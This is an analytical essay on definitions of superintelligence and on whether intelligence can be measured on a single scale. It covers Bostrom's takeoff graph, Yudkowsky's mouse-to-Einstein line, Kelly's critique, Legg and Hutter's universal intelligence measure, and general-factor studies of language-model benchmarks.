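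Yudkowsky and Soares connect prediction to steering by arguing that minds often have to steer to predict well. A scientist who wants to predict something new, for example, may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that she needs stronger magnets, and go and get them. That is plausible for difficult science, but it doesn't show that a system must steer anything beyond its own research. The definition doesn't settle whether good prediction requires steering, because it allows a system to be good at prediction and poor at steering, as Google Maps is.

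The book defines superintelligence separately, as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Like Bostrom's definition, this one requires dominance but allows exceptions, so it doesn't need to combine prediction and steering into a single score. But it leaves out the margin that Good and Bostrom included, so a machine slightly better than the best person at nearly every task would qualify.

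In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No". They accept that more hardware may not always produce a more intelligent machine and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people still far outdo chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between machines and people.

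The book uses more demanding language in places. It describes AIs as "much smarter" than they were in 2019, which suggests distances on a scale. It also warns of machines smarter than "humanity collectively", a higher standard than its definition, which, like Good's, compares the machine with one person at a time. One could apply this higher standard without a scale by comparing the machine, task by task, with the best that people can do together.

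## How superintelligence came to be described as one unlimited quantity

Good and Bostrom defined their terms by comparing a machine with people at many activities, and Yudkowsky came to doubt that he could give minds a number. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew pictures that show intelligence as a single line. Popular accounts have often copied these pictures and sometimes added numbers.

### Bostrom's takeoff graph

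On page 63 of his book, Bostrom plots machine intelligence against time. The curve starts far below a line called the human baseline, which represents a typical adult in a developed country with the information sources and technology of 2014. It then rises past the combined capability of all humanity to "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater than that combined capability.

In the chapter, Bostrom asks how long the climb from human level to superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff, would last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The researcher Katja Grace summarized the chapter for the reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). She says Bostrom probably intended the shape of the curve as an example, not a prediction.

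The length of a takeoff is measured in time, so it doesn't depend on how far apart one draws the levels on a graph. Suppose a machine reaches the human baseline in March 2040 and matches all of humanity in March 2042. It takes two years to get from the first level to the second whether the line for humanity is drawn just above the baseline or ten times as high, though the curve is steeper in the second case.

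The length can still depend on how one weights different abilities. Suppose a machine surpasses everyone at mathematics in 2030 but can't hold a sensible negotiation until 2040. It could cross the human baseline at any time from 2030 to 2040, depending on how much negotiation counts. Bostrom avoids this problem at the start of the curve, where he puts the best AI of 2014 far below the baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this passage as evidence that he ranks machines and people in an approximate linear order. They are right about the graph, because a curve has a definite height at every moment, even when a machine is better than people at some things and worse at others.

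Bostrom also marks a "crossover", the point after which the machine's own work drives most of its further improvement. The crossover appears on the same axis, but its position depends on how productive human researchers are. If they become more productive, a machine has to be more capable before its contribution outweighs theirs, so the crossover moves up. The level for strong superintelligence doesn't change, because Bostrom defines it by comparison with present-day humanity.

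One participant in the reading group wrote that modeling an intelligence explosion requires measuring intelligence, and asked how to do it. If one computer calculates twice as many square roots as another in the same time, is it twice as smart? Or is it smarter by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a certain number of days further ahead? The same history of improvements would have a differently shaped curve depending on which measure was used.

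### The line from mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky's picture is older. In lectures on the intelligence explosion, he drew a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, the range of minds that people meet in everyday life. He then drew a longer line for discussing AI, with a mouse and a chimpanzee at the left, then the village idiot and Einstein close together, still near the left, and a long stretch to the right of them.

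Yudkowsky explained the drawing in a 2008 post, *My Childhood Role Model*. He meant it to show that the differences among humans are very small compared with those among possible minds. He called the distance between the village idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. Far to the right he imagined minds from science fiction, such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admitted that using these fictional minds as evidence would be a fallacy.

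Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". He disputed Einstein's position on the line but did not question whether minds belong on a line.

Some readers of *Overcoming Bias* objected to Yudkowsky's scale. One wrote, "I don't buy the idea of intelligence as a scalar value." Another accepted the order of the points but asked what the scale was, since Einstein could be 20% smarter than this reader, three times smarter or ten times smarter, depending on the scale. A third pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by Yudkowsky's argument the mouse should be close to Einstein too.

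Another reader, Anna Salamon, suggested that the line might measure either the effort needed to design a mind or what the mind can accomplish. If it measures design effort, the village idiot and Einstein are close together, because they differ only as members of one species do, whereas evolution took hundreds of thousands of generations to produce the differences between chimpanzees and people. If it measures accomplishments, such as contributions to physics, the chimpanzee and the village idiot are both at zero and Einstein is far from them.

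Yudkowsky agreed that these were "conceptually different scales" and that his claim was less obvious for accomplishments. But he objected that a biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, could make the gap as large as one liked. He also wanted the line to represent whatever produces accomplishments, rather than the accomplishments themselves. Two copies of Einstein, one locked in an asylum and the other free to do physics, would be equally intelligent despite their different achievements. That is a good reason not to count achievements, but it doesn't supply another unit, and without one the spacing of the points is a matter of judgement.

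Brundage notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) that Bostrom, on page 70 of his book, follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Bostrom also presented the line of intelligence in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). There, AI starts at "zero intelligence" and reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee and then a village idiot, each after many years of hard work, and "a few moments later" it is beyond the physicist Ed Witten.

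In the talk, the line has become a forecast of AI progress, in which AI crosses a short distance in a short time. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example that if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach that of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. The blog's author had found this argument "really convincing" when he first heard it.

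AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes the same inference, that AI will pass through the human range very quickly because human brains are similar, and calls it wrong. Similar construction doesn't guarantee similar performance. A car with a broken fuel pump won't start, even if it is otherwise identical to one that does, and a mechanic might take a long time to find the fault. Developers could likewise spend years on the last few differences between a mediocre machine and a brilliant one, or they could spend only days. We can't tell which from how close two points are on Yudkowsky's line.

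### Stairs, school years and multiples

Later advocates changed the line in different ways. *Plenty of room above us* (2011) combines it with Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, and says that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is "dwarfed" by the difference between the idiot and a mouse. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) adds numbers. On its imaginary "IQ" scale, rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. It warns in capital letters that IQ doesn't work this way and that the scale is just an example. But the scale reverses Yudkowsky's point, because it puts 140 points between the village idiot and Einstein and only 30 between the chimpanzee and the village idiot.

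Tim Urban reached a much larger audience with a two-part essay on his blog, Wait But Why, in early 2015. The first part had 22,000 social media shares by the time the second came out, according to *The AI Revolution*, a forum post that predicted the essay would become the "go-to popular introduction" to the risks of AI. Guan (2015) recommended the essay as "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology.

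In the second part, *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), Urban defines superintelligence as AI that is "way smarter than any human, across the board". This definition keeps the breadth that Good and Bostrom required. Urban also distinguishes speed from quality, and argues that a chimpanzee's brain running thousands of times faster would still not reach the human level.

He then puts animals, people and machines on a staircase. A machine two steps above us would exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, and one on the second-highest step by as much as we exceed ants. But the superintelligence he has in mind is "far beyond anything on this staircase", and perhaps "a million times higher" than the position he draws for it. He writes that a machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, and later climb four steps every second.

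Unlike Yudkowsky's line, which had no units, Urban's staircase has countable steps, a climbing speed and a multiplier. He doesn't explain how to tell whether two steps are the same height, so nobody could check whether a machine had climbed four of them. He makes the same point better without the stairs, in his example of a skyscraper. A chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper but can't understand that people built it. Urban suggests that a machine could do things that we would be just as unable to understand, which is a claim about particular abilities.

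*Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes another passage of Urban's essay, in which an AI at the level of a village idiot improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level, then makes larger and larger improvements. Yudkowsky had compared the village idiot with Einstein to show how similar human brains are, but Urban turns their levels into stages in the growth of one program.

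Some popular accounts kept more of the original variety. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* says that Bostrom considers different forms of superintelligence, and quotes Good's definition with the condition that the machine be docile.

A chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) compares OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. The chart plots effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. A new method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute.

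Effective compute has meaningful ratios. Aschenbrenner cites estimates that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as training GPT-2, and he expected effective compute to grow by another factor of about 100,000 in the four years after GPT-4. But these ratios compare what goes into the models, so they don't show that GPT-4 was thousands of times more intelligent than GPT-2. To connect compute to school years, he also has to claim that models reliably improve as compute grows, and judge what age of child each model resembles.

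He acknowledges that this judgement is weak. He writes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven", much better than smart high school students at some tasks and unable to do others. He still thought that its "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that developers only had to remove some obvious handicaps. The chart shows the school years without these qualifications.

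Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has forecast artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than people. Saying how many times smarter one mind is than another requires a scale with a true zero and a unit, which a ranking doesn't need. The number would also depend on how the scale combined different abilities, as machine A's lead over the human did in the earlier worked example. "10,000 times" has a clear meaning when it refers to speed, as in Bostrom's example of a copied brain.

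In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Like Bostrom's definition, this includes a margin, allows for exceptions and doesn't require a total score. The institute had recommended Urban's staircase ten years earlier, so it has promoted both ways of describing superintelligence. The description by tasks is more useful for a prohibition because regulators can test a machine's performance on tasks but not its position on the staircase.

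### Kelly's charges

Kevin Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017. He argues that people who expect a superhuman AI to take over rely on several assumptions that have no evidence. The table compares the assumptions about the nature of intelligence with what Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote.

| What Kelly says believers assume | Verdict | What the texts contain |
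|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a single dimension, like loudness | Accurate only of the graphs | Yudkowsky's line and Bostrom's graph have one axis for intelligence; the definitions of superintelligence compare many activities |
| Minds stand on a ladder, each rung higher than the last | Accurate only of the graphs | The lines rank a few minds; the definitions don't rank every pair |
| Machine intelligence will grow exponentially on some single metric | Accurate only of the graphs | Bostrom's takeoff curve, and the equation he gives with it, treat intelligence as one variable |
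| Machines will have general-purpose intelligence | Accurate | Good requires all intellectual activities, Bostrom virtually all domains of interest |
| Intelligence has an infinite scale | Not found | Bostrom and Yudkowsky both refer to limits or optima |

Kelly names Bostrom's book as his example of a "literal, single-dimension, linear graph". He describes a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as if intelligence were "a sound level in decibels". His description fits the line from mouse to Einstein better than the takeoff graph, where the lowest marked level is an ordinary adult. It doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of superintelligence or his chapter on its three forms, and Bostrom had already rejected IQ as a measure of superintelligence.

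Loudness can be measured on more than one scale. A 60-decibel sound has 1,000 times the power of a 30-decibel sound, but people typically hear it as only about eight times as loud. So even if intelligence were as simple as loudness, one would still have to choose a scale before saying how many times more intelligence a machine had.

Kelly argues that there is no ladder by asking how one would rank eight animals, including an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. This is a strong objection to ranking all minds, and it applies directly to Urban, who drew a staircase and, according to a report by Knowledge at Wharton, told an audience that computers may end up above us on the evolutionary ladder. It applies less to Yudkowsky's line, which has only four labelled minds, and even the reader who asked for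 its scale accepted their order. But by continuing the line to the right, Yudkowsky implied that other minds would also have a place on it.

The objection to claims of exponential growth is partly about evidence. In 2017, Kelly thought that only the resources devoted to AI were growing exponentially, not its performance. Aschenbrenner's 2024 chart names the quantity that is growing, which is one of those resources, whereas Bostrom's curve is not based on any such quantity.

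The least accurate charge is Kelly's claim that belief in superhuman intelligence has at its core "the essential belief that intelligence has an infinite scale". In his TED talk, Bostrom says there is an "ultimate limit to information processing" and argues only that this limit is much higher for machines than for brains. Neurons fire perhaps 200 times a second, while transistors operate billions of times a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light. A computer can also be as big as a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull.

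Yudkowsky recommended his longer line for discussing "theoretical optima of rationality", meaning the best possible ways of thinking, and named two fictional beings for its "extreme right end". Good never claimed that intelligence was unlimited. Urban's "million times higher" and Son's 10,000 are finite figures, though extravagant ones.

Kelly then asks the better question of why the limit should be far above us, when people may already be at or near it. Bostrom's figures answer this well for speed and size, but they don't establish how much better a larger, faster machine would think. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested in 2015 that machines and people might both face a wall of rapidly growing complexity. He thought this could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains.

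Kelly claims that a machine can't excel at everything because every design involves trade-offs. This challenges the definitions, which require a very broad superiority. He also objects to treating intelligence as a single dimension, but this doesn't undermine the definitions because they need no total score.

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* lists 26 possible minds as an alternative to the ladder. One is like a human mind but faster, which is close to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Another is a "global supermind composed of millions of dumb minds in concert", which resembles his collective form. Kelly also expects people to invent ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology. Bostrom similarly explained quality superintelligence through talents that no human has the brain circuits for. Kelly and Bostrom agree that machine minds could differ greatly from one another. Kelly would call most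 of them "extra-human" instead of superhuman.

Kelly's list also includes a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is very close to Good's intelligence explosion, and calling each new mind "greater" ranks it above its maker. Kelly doesn't need a single scale for this, since each mind could be at least as good as its maker at everything and better at some things. But "smarter than humans" could then be meaningful in the same way, though he calls it a "meaningless concept".

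### Why the line spread

The line predates the popular writers. Good compared a lizard, a baby and Newton by their latent intelligence in 1962, more than fifty years before Urban drew his staircase. Bostrom himself helped spread the line. In his TED talk, he shows it and describes a superintelligence as "a really strong optimization process", but never gives his definition by domains. Someone who knew only the talk could reasonably conclude that he thinks of intelligence as a single quantity.

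Later, Urban added a multiplier to his staircase, Son attached one to intelligence itself, and Kelly attributed an infinite scale to people who had written about limits. The writers mostly didn't explain these changes, though Yudkowsky did say he drew his line to correct what he considered a parochial view of intelligence. Bostrom and Urban may have used a line because it is easier to show on a slide than a comparison across twenty domains. Another possible reason is that audiences already thought of minds as higher and lower, a habit Kelly traces to the ladder of being, on which people before Darwin placed animals below humans.

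It is also uncertain where Kelly got the idea of an infinite scale. He may have taken "far beyond us" to mean "without limit", or he may have heard enthusiasts make stronger claims than those in the books. Brundage complained in 2015 that the media often misrepresented Bostrom, but the articles he cited were attempts to dismiss the danger by pointing to the weaknesses of existing AI, rather than overstatements of Bostrom's claims.

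## Whether abilities can be put on a single scale

The writers who drew minds along a line gave no rule for placing a mind on it. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published such a rule, a formula that gives every possible agent one number for its intelligence. Other researchers have looked for a single scale in the test scores of people and, more recently, of language models.

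### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and robots. Their formula measures success at achieving goals in a wide range of environments. IQ would be unsuitable because it compares each individual with a group, and that group would change whenever engineers built better machines.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess. The rewards define the goal, so an environment includes both a situation and a goal.

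*Universal Intelligence* allows at most 1 unit of total reward in any environment. An agent's result there is the total it can expect to collect, a number from 0 to 1. The results from different environments then have to become one score. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones. They measured an environment's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the weight:

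Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and that stays within the reward limit. If an environment takes 3 bits to describe and the agent expects a reward of 0.8, that environment adds 0.8 ÷ 2³ = 0.1 to the score. If it takes 10 bits, the same reward adds less than 0.001.

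Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

The result is a single scale on which any two agents can be compared, and an agent with twice the score can expect twice the weighted reward. But no agent can score more than 1, so if a person scored 0.2, no machine could be more than five times as intelligent. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the best expected reward. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many.

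Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to turn the formula into a practical test.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length also depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measured length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and argued that the choice of machine hardly matters. A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator in front, and the translator is the same length for every program.

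The formula uses a program's length as an exponent, so 3 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 8, and 100 extra bits divide it by about 10^30. This is true even of a long program, whose length the extra bits barely change. In the following example, each of two environments has a program length that differs by only 3 bits between two reference machines.

| | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 | Agent X's reward | Agent Y's reward |
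|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Environment B | 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Across these two environments alone, X scores higher than Y on machine 1 (0.114 to 0.063) but lower on machine 2 (0.027 to 0.106).

Leike and Hutter later proved how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), they constructed reference machines that give enormous weight to one environment. An agent there receives normal rewards while it follows a particular set of instructions, but none ever again once it stops following them. On such a machine, an agent that follows the instructions scores close to the maximum, even if the instructions are to do nothing. With another choice of machine, the original AIXI scores close to zero. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

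They also called these reference machines unnatural. The measure might still work with a natural one, but nobody has satisfactorily defined "natural". One could require a machine whose programs are easy to translate to and from those of a standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for a different reason, rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor itself.

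Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments that a computer could simulate. If a brilliant agent and a foolish one choose differently at some point, one can always construct an environment that leads both to that point, then rewards the foolish choice forever and the brilliant one never. The foolish agent does better in that environment, so the brilliant one does not dominate it.

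A claim of dominance therefore needs a restricted list of domains, such as Good's "intellectual activities" or Bostrom's "domains of interest".

### The argument from many goals

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but conclude that no single scale can measure it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
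2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to sort these goals and environments into kinds and weight them.
4. Therefore, nobody can reduce general intelligence to a single linear quantity without making arbitrary choices.

Someone could reject the first premise by defining intelligence as whatever produces success, not as success itself. Yudkowsky wanted his line to represent something like intelligence in this sense. If one mechanism produced every ability, measuring that mechanism might avoid the problem of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a mechanism exists. For example, making out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no clear reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles.

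The second premise is hard to deny. People can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Legg and Hutter tried to refute that premise in advance with a formula that lets simplicity determine the weights. Leike and Hutter's result supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because simplicity determines the weights only after somebody has chosen a reference machine.

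One could instead count only the tasks that matter to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this anthropocentric, which is a fair objection to a measure of intelligence in general. The objection is weaker if we want to know whether machines could outdo people in science, business or war, because we then know which tasks to count. We would still have to decide how much science should count relative to business.

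The conclusion follows from the premises, but many comparisons are still possible. In the earlier worked example, machine B ranks above machine A if theorem proving counts more than twice as much as each of the other domains. The human ranks above B only if persuasion counts more than nine times as much as each of the others. Neither pair is a case of dominance, but the order of B and the human is much less sensitive to the weights than the order of the two machines. Someone hiring a negotiator might still give persuasion enough weight to choose the human.

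Some comparisons can therefore be clear even if close ones are arbitrary. Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that equally plausible models will give very different scores, those models may still agree on the order of some pairs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument is effective against a unique scale and against a ranking of every possible pair of minds, but it doesn't show that no mind is more intelligent than another.

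They add that a single scale loses a lot of information when different abilities correlate weakly. We need evidence to know how strongly abilities correlate, and the correlation may differ between people, animals and machines.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explains the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that the correlations appear in many populations and sets of tests, and that g helps to predict success at school and at work.

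Researchers often estimate g with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests were uncorrelated, this sum would capture 10% of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would capture 55%. In human data, it typically captures 40–60%.

A strong general factor, or g, doesn't prove that one thing in the brain causes it. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Others have suggested that each test draws on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use, or that abilities help one another develop during childhood. All three theories predict the same positive correlations between test scores. Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical summary, which is well established, and g as a cause, which remains a theory.

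The factor also describes only differences between people. If everyone who took the tests could recognise faces equally well, a test of face recognition would contribute nothing to g, although that ability might distinguish people from a machine. The correlations also need not hold outside the group tested. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to have larger vocabularies, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person and has no vocabulary.

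There is some evidence for a general factor in mice, but it comes from comparing mice with one another. Neither that factor nor the human one gives a number for comparing a mouse with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accordingly accept that IQ tests may indicate something broader in "one species", but deny that a language model's IQ score does.

### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in place of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one capabilities index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of these data captures about half the variation and that all its listed weights are positive.

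A second, much smaller component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the post named the component "Claudiness".

Most studies from 2026 found an even more dominant factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used by far the most models but took all the tests from one set of reasoning tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used well-known benchmarks of intelligence and practical ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar factor in tests of creativity. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, included benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, and counted each reasoning setting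 of a model as a separate model.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

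The percentages are only roughly comparable. For example, Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to a single test. Zhu's figure would be 74.5% if calculated in a similar way.

Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors accompany the large one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three explained more than would be expected by chance. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. Zhu thinks the number depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data, while the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the differing counts to unrepresentative choices of models and tests.

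These correlations weaken one part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case. The abilities that benchmarks measure correlate more strongly among existing language models than abilities do among people, so one number preserves most of the information about which model does better. But benchmarks cover only a small part of what a mind can do.

### Why the scores rise together

Scores on two unrelated abilities can be strongly correlated across models, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose two old models score 20 and 30 in mathematics, and two new ones score 80 and 90. In programming, the same four models score 30, 20, 90 and 80. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming, but the correlation across all four models is about 0.95.

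Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that models released years apart will come in the same order on almost any test, which can raise these correlations.

Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date by subtracting the part of each score that the date predicts. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 models and settings, the true change could be anything from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. Newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to train them, so the subtraction also removes real progress.

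Model size may have a similar effect. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after accounting for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. But how unified intelligence appears in these studies also depends partly on the units of the scores. When Kearns converted the raw scores with an S-shaped curve, without adjusting for size, the dominant factor split into factors with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion made the first factor more dominant, raising its share to 91.8%.

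Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies train with known benchmarks in mind. He also found signs that the factor was weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The later figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

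Epoch AI's post describes two possible explanations for the benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. The scores would look almost the same in both worlds. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It treats developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

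One could test this by giving models a task that nobody had trained them for and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are new to the models.

### Whether a summary number is useful

A single number predicts existing language models' benchmark scores well. Zhu hid the models' scores on one of four work-related benchmarks at a time and predicted them from each model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks. The average accounted for 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but that advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods.

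A company choosing between models can therefore learn a good deal from one number, whether the deep or the contingent explanation is correct. The number would be less useful for comparing models released at about the same time, because release date accounts for much of the variation between models.

### Whether the number is unique

People's g scores from different broad sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so it makes little difference which set one uses. For AI, the choice of method can matter much more. Zhu predicted the hidden scores from two single numbers, both calculated from the same eleven benchmarks. The simple average accounted for 77% of the differences in the hidden scores, while the first of the three factors alone accounted for 11%.

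Epoch AI's index shows which parts of a scale come from the data and which from its designers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains how the index converts scores into distances:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 88% is 2 units above it, so the two models are 3 units apart. A different S-shaped curve would give a different distance, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores equally well.

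The zero and the unit are also conventions. Epoch AI first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of 2.7 on its index and later 150, because it changed how it set the scale. It calls a value taken alone "an abstract number". Lewis thinks the models would stay in broadly the same order under most changes of method. The distances between them would change, so the index is much better evidence that one model is ahead of another than of how far ahead it is.

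### Whether the scale extends to far more capable systems

On Epoch AI's curve, with a equal to 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty, and 98% puts it about 4 units above. No finite distance gives a score of 100%. If a system answered every question on every benchmark correctly, the scores would show only that it was above the highest difficulty on the scale.

Researchers can write harder benchmarks and connect them to the old ones through models tested on both. The index already works this way, but it assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the scores determine only a ranking. He also warns that designers choose benchmarks that separate current models, so steady growth on the index may partly reflect those choices.

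The correlations between abilities may not continue either. If they are contingent, a machine could become vastly better at designing machines while its other abilities did not improve. One could still calculate its average score, but the average would no longer predict how well it did at any particular task. People are already hard to place on the scale used for models, because many can solve visual puzzles that language models have failed to solve, but fail science questions that the models answer easily.

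Universal intelligence extends to any agent, however capable, but nobody can calculate it, and how it ranks agents depends on the choice of reference machine. Measures based on winning also extend easily, but they give odd results. Lewis observes that the best chess programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played, so measured by the odds of winning they are infinitely better than people. He argues that much of that lead comes from people eventually making a clear mistake, which the programs don't do.

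## Whether one system could exceed people in nearly every domain

Good required his machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities, and Bostrom required superintelligence to do so in virtually all domains of interest. Neither definition depends on a single scale of intelligence, but both men had to assume that some possible mind would be no worse than people at anything important.

The most direct objection to the definitions is that a system can be strong in some domains only by being weak in others. Kevin Kelly, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have all made similar arguments.

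### Trade-offs in design

Kelly presents the point as a rule of engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs tolerably and none very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, he writes, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything she does. He expects the same of artificial minds.

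Kelly's rule is plausible, but it compares a general machine with the best specialised machines, whereas Good and Bostrom compared a general machine with people. Suppose that ability in each of three domains depends on how much computing a mind uses for it. A brain has 30 units of computing and uses 10 for each domain, while a computer has 90. A computer that uses all 90 for mathematics will be much better at mathematics than one that uses 30 for each domain, as Kelly's rule predicts. But the second computer still uses three times as much computing as the brain in every domain.

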